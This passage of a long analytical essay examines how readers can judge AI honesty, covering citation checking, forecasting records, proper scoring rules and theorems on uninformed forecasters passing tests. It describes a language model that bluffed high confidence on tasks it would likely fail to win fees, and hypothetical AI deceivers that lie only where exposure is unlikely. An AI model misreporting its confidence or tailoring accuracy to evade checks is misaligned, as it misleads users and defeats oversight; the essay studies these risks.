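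Neither percentage is exact. In a small audit, only 67% of the appeals to authority that the software detected were genuine, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%, and nobody knows how many it missed. The 1.33% probably understates how many links users saw, because the saved conversations from ChatGPT and Gemini have no separate field for sources shown on screen. Many of the answers also come from before web search became common. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested in 2026 had web search and instructions to cite sources, and they cited them far more often. Even at 21%, appeals to authority would outnumber explicit addresses by about 16 to 1.

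A phrase such as "research shows that heat pumps do well in old houses" appeals to a deceiver because it may have some of the credibility of a citation with little risk of refutation. It could raise u, the payoff from an uncheckable claim in the separation condition. Biswas and Lin didn't measure trust, so their data can't show whether such phrases increase it.

Users asked for support or disputed the claim in 28.7% of their replies to these answers. This figure isn't comparable with the 1% from the Google logs, because it leaves out every answer that received no reply, and the records don't show clicks or searches elsewhere. The only checks they show are questions to the chatbot itself, such as "Are you sure?" Such questions may prompt a careless system to correct a mistake, but a deceptive one could repeat the lie. As in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a minority of users were far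 more sceptical than the rest. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers.

### When it makes sense not to check

These readers may be behaving sensibly. According to a study cited by Yazan and colleagues, 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking, and nobody has time to check them all. Suppose that 16% of citations are bad, and that a full check takes 10 minutes and finds half of the bad ones. Checking then saves time on average only if relying on a bad citation would waste more than about two hours of the reader's time. The real threshold is higher, because a claim can be true even when its citation is bad. Very few Google searches matter that much, but the decision to buy a heat pump does.

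Low stakes may also explain some of the laboratory results. Yazan and colleagues paid a bonus of £0.10 per question, which their participants earned in about 29 seconds at their hourly rate, so spending several minutes on a check made no financial sense. People may well check more when their own health or money is involved, and those who spoke to Warren and colleagues said they do. Participants in the experiment were also more sceptical of medical answers. But the browsing logs don't separate important searches from trivial ones, so there is no direct evidence of how often people check when it matters. Low stakes also can't be the whole explanation if some people never check anything, as Yazan and colleagues found.

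A reader who sensibly decides not to check a citation still has to decide how much weight to give it. Where nobody is likely to check, honest and deceptive systems provide links alike, so links should hardly change the reader's opinion. Participants in Li and Aral's experiment gave them some weight anyway. They could justify this if they had reason to think that other people check such citations and that the system faces consequences when those people find errors.

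But an answer in a private chat has only one reader, who may be the first person able to check whether a cited source supports it, even when the source is popular. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit supplied 15% of the sources in the AI summaries that Pew Research Center examined. Thousands of people may have read and corrected a Wikipedia article, but they haven't checked whether it supports a sentence that an AI system has just written.

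Reports of other users' experience affect readers' trust. Another group in Li and Aral's experiment saw a line below each answer stating what percentage of users had found such information helpful. Low percentages reduced trust by 0.21 points compared with high ones, more than twice the effect of adding links. But the researchers had generated the percentages at random, and participants had no way to check them.

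## What a record of predictions can show

Someone has to open the source to check a citation, but the outcome of a dated prediction arrives without anyone looking for it. The owner of the old house will receive a heating bill in March anyway, and can compare it with last year's in a minute. Nobody can look up the outcome beforehand. A system that cites a field trial can know whether the trial exists, so it can choose which false references to risk. When it forecasts next winter's bill, it can know which of its forecasts will fail only to the extent that it is good at forecasting.

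### How laypeople can recognise an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how someone who knows nothing about a field can decide which of two disagreeing specialists to believe. He calls a statement "esoteric" if only experts can assess it and "exoteric" if anyone can. An esoteric statement can become exoteric. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone outdoors there on that day will be able to tell. If someone's predictions of this kind keep turning out to be right, a layperson can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the person has some special knowledge.

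Repairs can provide the same evidence. Most people can't say what would fix a broken air conditioner, but they can tell whether it works after the repair. Goldman adds that many such questions have so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely. If only one of 10,000 medicines would cure a patient, picking it by chance on the first try is about as unlikely as correctly guessing 13 coin tosses in a row.

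Goldman concedes that laypeople can seldom get hold of experts' track records. A juror can't leave the courtroom to investigate how often an expert witness has been right. Goldman suggests that a proven expert's record can also count as evidence for people the expert has trained or vouched for. This is riskier with AI systems, because a developer may market a new model as the successor to one with a good record, although the new model has made no forecasts yet.

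Goldman's argument is about expertise, which means having many true beliefs in a field and being able to reach more of them. Goldman discusses lying separately, along with interests and biases. One study he cites found that 38% of research reports on cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions when non-profits funded them, compared with 5% when drug companies did. That gap probably reflects incentives more than skill, and a record of skill would not have revealed it.

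### Scoring a probability

Counting an 80% forecast as right or wrong ignores the stated probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

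Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of an event is p but states r. The expected score is

p·(1 − r)² + (1 − p)·r² = p·(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second is the penalty for stating a probability other than the one you believe, and it is zero only when r equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90%, and 0.30 for saying 100%.

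Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test, such as one that uses the plain difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 by saying 70% but only 0.30 by saying 100%, and so would do best to exaggerate.

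### When the forecaster cares about the decision

This proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. Suppose an AI system earns a commission on heat pumps. It believes there is a 60% chance that a heat pump would lower the owner's bill, but the owner will buy one only if the forecast is at least 80%. Saying 80% worsens the system's expected score by (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04. If the commission is worth more to the system than 0.04 points, it will exaggerate.

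Small exaggerations carry especially small penalties, because the penalty is the square of the exaggeration. Overstating a probability by 5 percentage points loses only 0.0025 points on average. In Kartik's main example, the penalty for lying also grew with the square of the lie's size, and almost everyone in that model exaggerated.

A forecast can also affect which outcomes people observe. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) mentions work by Othman and Sandholm, among others, on how guarantees of truthful reporting can fail when outcomes depend on the decision. Suppose a homeowner will install either a heat pump or new windows, whichever an AI system rates as more likely to lower the bill. The system believes the chances are 60% for the heat pump and 10% for the windows. If it reports those figures, the owner buys the heat pump and the system's expected Brier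 score is 0.24. If it instead reports 5% for the heat pump and 10% for the windows, the owner buys the windows and the expected score improves to 0.09, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict. The false forecast improves the system's expected score by leading the owner to the worse choice, and nobody finds out how the heat pump would have done.

### How many predictions it takes

Even without such incentives, evidence about skill builds up slowly. Suppose one system gets 80% of its yes-or-no predictions right and another gets 70%. A correct prediction is only 1.14 times as likely to come from the better system (0.8/0.7), so one success barely distinguishes them.

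Telling them apart reliably takes about 120 predictions. This allows a 5% chance of mistaking the 70% system for a better one, and an 80% chance of recognising the 80% system. The standard formula is

n = [(1.645·√(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842·√(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 119,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the distances on a bell curve, in standard deviations, that correspond to those two probabilities. On average, the better system gets 96 of 120 predictions right and the other gets 84, and a reader would want to see at least 93 before concluding that a system is better than 70%. At one prediction a week, this takes more than two years. Distinguishing a 75% system from a 70% one takes about 500 predictions, or nearly ten years.

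These figures are valid only if the predictions are independent. If a system forecasts the heating bills of 120 houses for the same mild winter, most of the forecasts will be right or wrong together, and the record may provide little more evidence than a handful of independent predictions.

An AI system could answer thousands of forecasting questions in a day, so the wait for outcomes is usually what limits how fast its record grows. In July 2024, 39 people with exceptional forecasting records, known as superforecasters, took part in ForecastBench, a public forecasting test. Their questions included 90 from prediction websites, of which only 57 had an answer two years later, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). A developer may well have replaced an AI model several times in that period, so a long record often belongs to a model that nobody uses any more.

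### Ways to make a record look better

A forecaster can avoid failure by being vague, and even a question that looks clear can leave room for argument. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander gives "Will the US attack Iran?" as an example of a forecasting contest question. Answering it requires a deadline and a definition of "attack". In a later post, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets are always trying to game the criteria that decide which answer counts as correct.

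A forecaster can also publicize its successes and leave out the rest. If 1,000 systems guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, about one will get all ten right, and its developer can advertise a perfect record. A developer with a single system can do the same by making many forecasts and publishing only the correct ones. Readers therefore need a complete list of the forecasts, with proof that they were made before the events.

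Some predictions change what happens. If the system predicts a high heating bill, the owner may turn the heating down, making the prediction wrong. A prediction that a bank will fail can cause the withdrawals that ruin it. A deceptive system with enough influence could build a good record by predicting events that its own predictions cause.

### How good AI forecasters are now

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on the kinds of questions that contests use. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI first won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, in September 2026. According to Alexander, people took the top two places in the spring contest and an AI came third.

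A cup has only about fifty questions, and Alexander warns that luck plays a large part. By the calculation above, fifty yes-or-no predictions would have less than a 50% chance of showing that an 80% accurate forecaster is better than 70% accurate. But the rest of the leaderboard also matters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

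Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
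| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would occur by chance about 94% of the time. The professionals still had the four best individual scores. Choosing the right bots also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

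Dominus raises a different problem, which is that competitors can score well on ForecastBench by copying someone else's estimate. Half of the questions come from prediction websites, and competitors see the site's own estimate, or "market price", from ten days before their forecasts are due. Repeating this number would have scored 70.9 on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher than 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6, and the best-known AI entry, from the company Cassi AI, scored 76.6.

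A respectable score on these questions may therefore show only that a system can copy. The score would not show whether the system had presented a copied number as its own analysis, just as reading a cited page doesn't reveal whether the answer depended on it. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed much sign of beating it, and chance alone would have produced about two such results among so many entries. These two still deserve some credit, because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

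People who want advice usually ask what will happen if they do something, and AI systems have less of a record on these questions. Alexander reports that in tests about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. They have probably improved since. But a causal forecast can be impossible to score in the real world. If the owner installs a heat pump, nobody will see what the bill would have been without it. So researchers are testing AI systems on a strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see both results.

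### Why a good score leaves honesty open

These contests are good evidence of skill, at least on the kinds of questions they include. But a proper scoring rule gives every forecaster who wants a good score a reason to state its true probabilities, whether or not it is honest. A reader therefore can't use the scores to distinguish an honest forecaster from a deceiver, and a patient deceiver might build up a good record in order to exploit it later. A forecaster who knows nothing can even pass some calibration tests.

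Poor forecasts aren't a reliable sign of deceit either. Alexander notes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. People with no motive to play down AI progress made this mistake, so the same mistake by an AI system isn't good evidence that it did so on purpose.

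A good record makes later errors easier to interpret. Suppose a system has forecast energy prices accurately for years, then makes far too optimistic forecasts about a heat pump that its developer sells. Carelessness is a less likely explanation than it would be for a system with no record. To find out whether the developer's financial interest is to blame, someone would have to compare the system's forecasts with and without that interest.

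### An AI that predicts its own success

*The Confidence Game* (October 2026) makes this comparison for forecasts that AI systems make all the time about whether they can do a task. Arghal and colleagues imagine a software engineer who can write each new feature herself or pay an AI agent to do it. Before she decides, the agent reports high or low confidence. It earns its fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. If she writes the feature herself, she doesn't learn whether the agent would have succeeded.

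In an invented example, a finished feature is worth 100 to the engineer, writing it herself takes effort she values at 50, and the agent's fee is 20. She gets 50 by doing the work herself. Delegating gets her an average of 100 times the agent's chance of success, minus 20, so she should delegate when that chance is above 70%. The agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and only the agent can tell which is which. Ideally, it would report high confidence on the easy tasks and low confidence on the hard ones.

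Some agents in the model always report honestly. Others, which Arghal and colleagues call strategic, report whatever earns them the most in fees over two rounds. In the last round, a strategic agent no longer has a reputation to protect, so it claims high confidence whenever this would win the fee. Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting isn't an equilibrium in the first round either, even though the agent still has reason to keep the engineer's trust.

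To see why, suppose that all agents report honestly and the engineer knows it. She then takes every high-confidence report to mean that the task is easy. Even easy tasks fail 10% of the time, so she attributes any failure to bad luck and thinks no worse of the agent's honesty. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee, and lose nothing if the task fails, so universal honesty can't last. In the inspection game, readers stopped checking when nobody lied. Here the engineer still sees every failure of a delegated task, but as long as she believes that nobody lies, she doesn't treat failures as evidence of dishonesty.

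A strategic agent bluffs more when the engineer trusts it more, because a trusting engineer attributes more failures to luck. If she would still trust the agent after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, a bluff wins the current fee but loses the next one 70% of the time. The agent then bluffs on every hard task if the current fee matters to it more than 70% as much as the next one, and on only some of them otherwise. When it bluffs on only some, making it more patient changes how often the engineer forgives a failure but not how often the agent bluffs.

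Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and gave the model its true chance of success on each task, so ignorance of its own ability couldn't explain a false report. They tested 100 combinations of how much the user trusted the agent and how much the current fee mattered. The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

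The model's own expectations explain most of this. The researchers asked it how much it expected to earn from each report, now and in the next round. When it expected one report to earn more than the other, it chose that report 95% of the time. Where the theory predicted bluffing on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72% of them, apparently because it underestimated how likely the user was to accept a high-confidence report. When acceptance was certain, its estimate averaged 68%. If this explanation is right, the model's honest reports on hard tasks are weak evidence of honesty, and a model that understood users better would bluff more.

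If half of all tasks are easy, a task on which this model reports high confidence has only a 64% chance of being easy. A low-confidence report is much more informative, since about 96% of such reports come from hard tasks. The model's modest claims therefore deserve more trust than its strong ones, as is also true of Kartik's exaggerators.

In the example, an honest agent would gain the engineer 1,000 per 100 tasks compared with doing everything herself, but the bluffing removes that whole benefit. A high-confidence report from the bluffing agent means a 68% chance of success, just below the 70% she needs, so she should ignore the agent. If she took its reports at face value, she would end up about 140 worse off than without the agent. Across the settings that Arghal and colleagues examined, a trusting user lost 68% of the potential gains. Users who understood the agent's strategy could avoid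 less than a third of that loss, because scepticism can't recover information missing from the reports. More capable agents reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it.

In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its own chance of being right. When the researchers simply asked for its confidence, it averaged 82%, and 73% of its answers were correct. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 to 19 percentage points. Its confidence also predicted less well which answers were right. When it stated at least 90% confidence, 87% of its answers were correct outside the game and 74% in it. Because the reports changed when the researchers varied the incentive, the experiment is better evidence of strategic misreporting than a poor forecasting record would be.

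The experiment still may not show how AI systems treat their customers. The model was playing a game with an explicit fee, and it may have regarded a bluff as a legitimate move, as a poker player would. The user was a mathematical rule, not a person. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human approval could create a similar incentive without anyone intending it, but they didn't test this.

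The agent in this game has much less reason to be honest than a forecaster in a contest, because its fee doesn't depend on whether it was right. Suppose the engineer paid only for successful work and charged the agent a penalty for each failure. With the invented numbers, a bluff on a hard task would on average earn 30% of the fee and cost 70% of the penalty, so it would lose money if the penalty were more than 43% of the fee. On easy tasks, the agent would still gain from reporting high confidence unless the penalty exceeded nine times the fee. A refund without a penalty wouldn't deter bluffing, because a bluff would still earn something on average and an honest low-confidence report would earn nothing.

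## How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a test

The AI agent that claimed high confidence to win its fee knew how likely it was to succeed. A forecaster can also bluff by claiming knowledge it doesn't have, and making a falsifiable prediction can carry very little risk for it. Ten coin tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences. Suppose a bluffer picks one at random and announces a theory that it won't occur. The theory is falsifiable, since the tosses could refute it, but the chance that they will is only 1 in 1,024. This holds even if someone has rigged the coins, because whichever sequence comes up, the bluffer had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking it.

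An AI system could do much the same for the owner of the old house by predicting that next winter's heating bill won't be exactly £412.37. The owner could check this in seconds but would learn nothing about heat pumps or the system.

Economists have studied whether any test can pass experts who know the true probabilities and fail bluffers who don't. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys surprising results in which someone who knows the test but nothing about the events can pass it. These results concern knowledge, so they bear on honesty only when a speaker pretends to know something. They don't cover an expert who knows the right probabilities and lies about them.

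### Good calibration without any knowledge

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can achieve this by choosing forecasts partly at random, whatever the weather does.

The randomness is essential. Without it, a hostile rainmaker who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method could work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then miss by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster randomises, the rainmaker knows only how likely each possible forecast is and can't reliably do the opposite.

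Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that some random method always works. If the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance, they can stay calibrated by working out the probability of rain each day and announcing it, rounded to the nearest 10%. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker could use. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that a single random strategy does well against all of them. This step is valid because the game is finite and the players can randomise. Hart uses the fact that every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children, to show why the same reasoning usually fails.

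Hart also shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N. Reducing the error to 10 percentage points takes at most 1,000 days, and reducing it to 5 points takes at most 8,000, or about 22 years. The proof doesn't include a procedure for making each day's forecast, but other papers give explicit ones. According to Hart, many journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and the paper came out seven years after its first version.

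Calibration is a weak test even without such tricks. If rainy and dry days alternate, someone who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but gives no clue about which days will be rainy. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, compare this with forecasts of 90% before each rainy day and 10% before each dry one. These forecasts are slightly miscalibrated, since it always rains after a 90% forecast, but they are far more informative. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two forecasters correctly, at 0.25 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

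The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a "refinement" score, which reflects how well the forecaster sorts rainy days from dry ones. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the whole Brier score, because anyone can make the calibration error as small as they like. Measuring calibration with a different scoring rule wouldn't prevent this. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that a method which removes the calibration error under the Brier score also removes it under every other proper scoring rule with bounded penalties.

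A tester can't set a pass mark for the Brier score without knowing how predictable the events are. A score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect for a fair coin, but it is terrible for weather that alternates predictably. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't show whether a single forecaster knows the true probabilities.

### Why other tests have the same problem

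Foster and Vohra also describe a much more general theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni. It applies to any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of periods and that, at least 95% of the time, passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass any such test at least 95% of the time, whatever happens, by using a random method suited to that test.

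The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. Nature can draw the true probabilities from a lottery, but a lottery over probabilities is itself a set of probabilities. A forecaster who knew the lottery could announce that set, and the test would have to pass it because it would be the truth. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to any lottery nature might use, and the minimax theorem again provides one strategy that works against all of them.

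Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the tester picks it from a known set of tests, all of which a forecaster who knows the truth would pass. The bluffer can treat the secret test as a random mixture of the tests in that set and prepare for the mixture.

Testing for longer does not help much either. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) presents a test with no deadline that no bluffer can be sure of surviving forever. But *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that for every test that accepts the truth with high probability, a bluffer can pick any period in advance, even a thousand years, and survive that long with almost the same probability as a real expert.

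These theorems show that a successful bluff exists, but carrying it out may be very hard. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that a bluffer can pass only by factoring numbers, a problem that experts thought had no fast solution, so the bluffer may need far more computing power than the tester. Foster and Vohra suggest being sceptical when a forecaster passes a test far simpler than itself. This advice seems to apply to AI systems, which are much more complicated than most of the tests people give them, although nobody has shown that any AI system bluffs in this way.

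### Fining experts whose theories fail

A tester could also try to deter bluffers with a fine. In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) use this idea to test the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientific theories are those that observations could refute. Under their contract, the tester pays the expert for a falsifiable theory and fines the expert if the data ever refute it. An expert who declines the contract gets nothing.

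In the simplest example, the tester will draw one ball from an urn, and the expert has to name a colour that won't come up. Suppose there are ten possible colours, and the expert gets 1 for accepting the test but is fined 10 if the named colour is drawn. An informed expert, who has looked inside the urn, can name the rarest colour. It makes up at most a tenth of the balls, so the average fine is at most 1 and the expert doesn't lose on average by accepting. A bluffer who picks a colour at random breaks even on average, because the chance of a fine is one in ten whatever the urn contains. Always saying "blue" wouldn't give the bluffer this protection, since the urn might be full of blue balls.

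Raising the fine above 10 would deter the bluffer, but it would also deter an honest expert who had looked in the urn and found equal numbers of every colour. Asking experts to rule out several colours has the same drawback, because it raises the risk for both. A fine can separate the two only if the bluffer is more likely to pay it, and when the colours are equally common, both are equally likely to pay.

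The result is more striking when data keep arriving. The expert's theory must then go on ruling things out forever, and the tester can keep checking forever and make the fine as large as they like. Bluffers should still accept. With coin tosses, a bluffer can divide the future into blocks of 12 tosses, then 13, then 14 and so on, and rule out one randomly chosen sequence in each block. The chance that any of these sequences ever comes up in its block is at most

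1/4,096 + 1/8,192 + 1/16,384 + … = 1/2,048.

If the fine is 1,000 times the reward, the bluffer pays less than half the reward in fines on average. If the fine is larger, the bluffer can start with longer blocks. Olszewski and Sandroni assume that the bluffer judges the contract by the worst data that could arrive. Even this pessimism doesn't help the tester, because the risk of a fine is small whatever the data.

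They also consider "verification contracts", which pay the expert when the data agree with the theory. The expert may have to pay a fee at the start, but can't lose anything later. If an informed expert would accept such a contract whatever the true probabilities were, a bluffer would accept it too, provided that payments in the distant future are small. An expert who announced the true probabilities would at least break even, whatever they were, so the minimax theorem again guarantees that a bluffer can do the same by choosing a theory at random in the right way. Under a slightly different assumption about payments, an expert who could learn the truth at a small cost would do better to save the money and bluff.

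### A penalty that does deter bluffers

Olszewski and Sandroni call a contract a "refutation contract" if the expert may be paid at the start but can only lose money afterwards. The contract that fines experts for refuted theories is one example, and it fails, but they construct another that works, based on Popper's example of the theory that all swans are white.

Suppose people observe one swan per period, and an expert's theory is that each has a 99% chance of being white. The tester offers to pay the expert 0.1 immediately, and to fine the expert 1 if the first non-white swan appears after at least 459 white ones. If the theory is true, the chance of this is just under 1%, so the expert expects to pay less than 0.01 in fines and accepts the offer. For any other theory, the tester calculates a different run length in the same way.

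A bluffer can still choose a theory at random, but this no longer protects against every outcome. For any random method, at least 90% of the theories it produces have run lengths below some number, perhaps a million. If more white swans than that appear before the first non-white one, the bluffer has at least a 90% chance of paying the fine, and the average loss is at least 0.8. A bluffer who judges the contract by its worst case will therefore refuse it.

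The contract depends heavily on this pessimism. The bluffer loses only if a very long run of white swans ends with a non-white one, and a bluffer who thought this unlikely would take the 0.1. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge the weakness and mention a more complex contract under which bluffers fail on many more sequences. However, *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* shows that, given any probability distribution over the data, a bluffer can still arrange to be fairly safe on a set of sequences whose total probability is as close to 100% as the bluffer likes.

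An AI system that has learned to maximise its average reward in training would have no obvious reason to focus on the worst case, so a contract that deters an extreme pessimist might have no effect on it.

### What gives a real expert the advantage

The bluffer's success in the urn example depends on the informed expert having nothing more to learn. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that falsifiability can expose worthless theories if the informed expert can acquire additional information. The urn example suggests how this could work if the fine is 20, so that a bluffer loses 1 on average. An expert who knows only that the colours are equally common would also lose 1 on average. But if this expert could pay 0.5 to narrow the ball's colour down to five, they could safely rule out one of the others, for a profit of 0.5.

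Another approach is to limit the theories that experts may propose. The minimax argument works only if every mixture of permitted theories is also permitted. Suppose that experts may only say that a coin has some fixed chance of landing heads, and that the true chance is either 10% or 90%. A bluffer would like to announce an equal mixture of the two, but the rules forbid it, so the bluffer has to commit to one number. A hundred tosses will probably show whether that number was wrong.

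*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) restricts the expert to more realistic theories, including the standard ones in statistics. People must be able to learn from data how to use the theory, so that they eventually make good predictions about the distant future. The expert has to name a date by which there will be enough data for a sharp prediction about future frequencies. A real expert passes, while a bluffer can't be sure of naming a suitable date. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) similarly finds that bluffers can pass when experts may hold any opinion, but that a tester can stop them by restricting which opinions are allowed. However, a tester who excludes the wrong theories will reject an expert who is right.

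The most practical approach is probably to compare experts with each other. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) considers two experts, one of whom knows the true probabilities, and compares how likely each expert's forecasts made the actual data. Suppose one expert gives each of 30 days an 80% chance of rain, the other gives each day 50%, and it rains on 24 of them. The data are then about 325 times as likely under the first expert's forecasts. If the second expert had said 75%, the ratio would be only 1.2. The test can fail to identify the real expert when the two experts' forecasts are close, but then it matters less whom the tester believes.

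The minimax argument no longer protects the bluffer when there is a rival. The bluffer can announce the average of everything nature might do, but a rival who knows what nature actually did will make better forecasts. Comparing forecasters also improves calibration tests. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when the other gave a particular forecast. Someone who always says 50% may be calibrated overall, but not on the days when a good rival says 90%. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2019) extends the comparison to contracts. Because experts don't know how much their rivals know, a tester can write a contract that informed experts accept and cautious bluffers refuse.

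Comparing experts can expose a bluffer only if the bluffer doesn't know the rival's forecasts in advance. Otherwise it can copy them, as many competitors on ForecastBench could have copied the market price. At least one of the experts must also know the truth. According to Foster and Vohra, Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if none does, they can all pass the comparison with false forecasts, without coordinating.

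### Judging an AI system's predictions

We therefore learn little about what an AI system knows from whether its prediction is falsifiable in principle. It is more useful to ask how likely a competent rival thought the prediction was to come true. Suppose the system gives an 80% chance that a heat pump will cut the owner's bill by at least a quarter, and a heating engineer gives this only a 10% chance. If the bill does fall by that much, the result was eight times as likely on the system's forecast as on the engineer's. If the engineer had said 75%, the ratio would be about 1.07, and the owner would learn almost nothing about which of them to trust. A prediction that the bill won't be exactly £412.37 is even less informative, because everyone would agree with it.

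One success could still be luck, so the comparison has to include the failures. If the engineer's 10% is right, a system that makes ten such predictions about unrelated houses will get one right on average. But each failure favours the engineer's estimate by a ratio of 4.5 (0.9/0.2), so one success and nine failures together favour it by about 95,000 to 1.

A suitable rival may be harder to find for an AI system than for a weather forecaster. Two chatbots that learned from much the same text may make the same mistakes, and comparing their forecasts would not reveal those mistakes. A rival with different sources of information, such as an engineer who has visited the house, would be a better check. The owner should also ask for both forecasts before either forecaster has seen the other's.

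A system that claims to know better than the engineer but keeps losing lacks the knowledge it claimed. It may have been bluffing, or it may have believed its own guesses. The record of forecasts is the same either way, so someone would have to check separately whether the system had any sign that it was guessing.

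## Being accurate only where checking is likely

A deceiver that knows the truth can choose where to lie, unlike a bluffer who knows nothing and has to guess everywhere, so the separation condition applies to each of the deceiver's claims separately. If the deceiver can estimate how likely readers are to expose each false claim, it will practice selective accuracy, telling the truth where exposure is likely and lying where it isn't.

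Suppose an AI system earns a commission on heat pumps and tells the owner of the old house three things. It cites a page of the trial report for the statistic that bills fell by 12% on average. It summarises the 40-page report as showing that savings didn't depend on insulation. It also advises that, in its judgement, a heat pump would suit this house better than new windows. The table gives invented but plausible chances that the owner would catch a lie in each part. The last column shows how large the penalty must be, as a multiple of the gain, to make that lie unprofitable when a vague answer earns nothing.

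| Part of the answer | Someone checks | A check reveals the lie | Chance of exposure | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited statistic | 30% | 90% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Summary of the report | 10% | 30% | 3% | 32 |
| Advice | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 199 |

With a penalty of 9, the deceiver reports the statistic correctly but lies in the summary and the advice. Raising the penalty to 50 makes the summary honest too, but the advice stays false. The advice is the hardest part to expose because the owner never sees how the alternative would have turned out, and even an owner who regretted the purchase couldn't tell a lie from an honest misjudgement.

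The deceiver can rely on rough estimates here. With a penalty of 9, it only has to know whether each chance of exposure is above or below 10%, and none is close to that threshold. The true statistic also helps the deceiver, since an owner who confirms it may trust the rest of the answer more.

### What passed checks are worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is deceptive, then checks ten of its claims and finds them all true. Assume for simplicity that honest systems always pass and that a check always reveals a lie. If a deceptive system lies in 20% of its claims and can't tell which ones the reader will check, its chance of passing all ten checks is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The reader's suspicion should then fall to 0.11/1.11, or about 10%. But if a deceptive system is always accurate where readers check, it always passes, and the reader's suspicion should stay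 at 50%.

There are cases in between, because a deceiver may predict the checks imperfectly.

| Share of checked claims that a deceiver lies about | Suspicion after 10 passed checks | Suspicion after 100 passed checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 45% | 12% |
| 5% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 10% | almost 0 |

More checks can make up for a deceiver's partial ability to predict which claims readers will check, but they don't help if it predicts perfectly. The relevant figure is the share of lies among the claims that readers actually check. The system with the commission lied in two of its three claims, but a reader who only looks up its statistics is still in the top row of the table.

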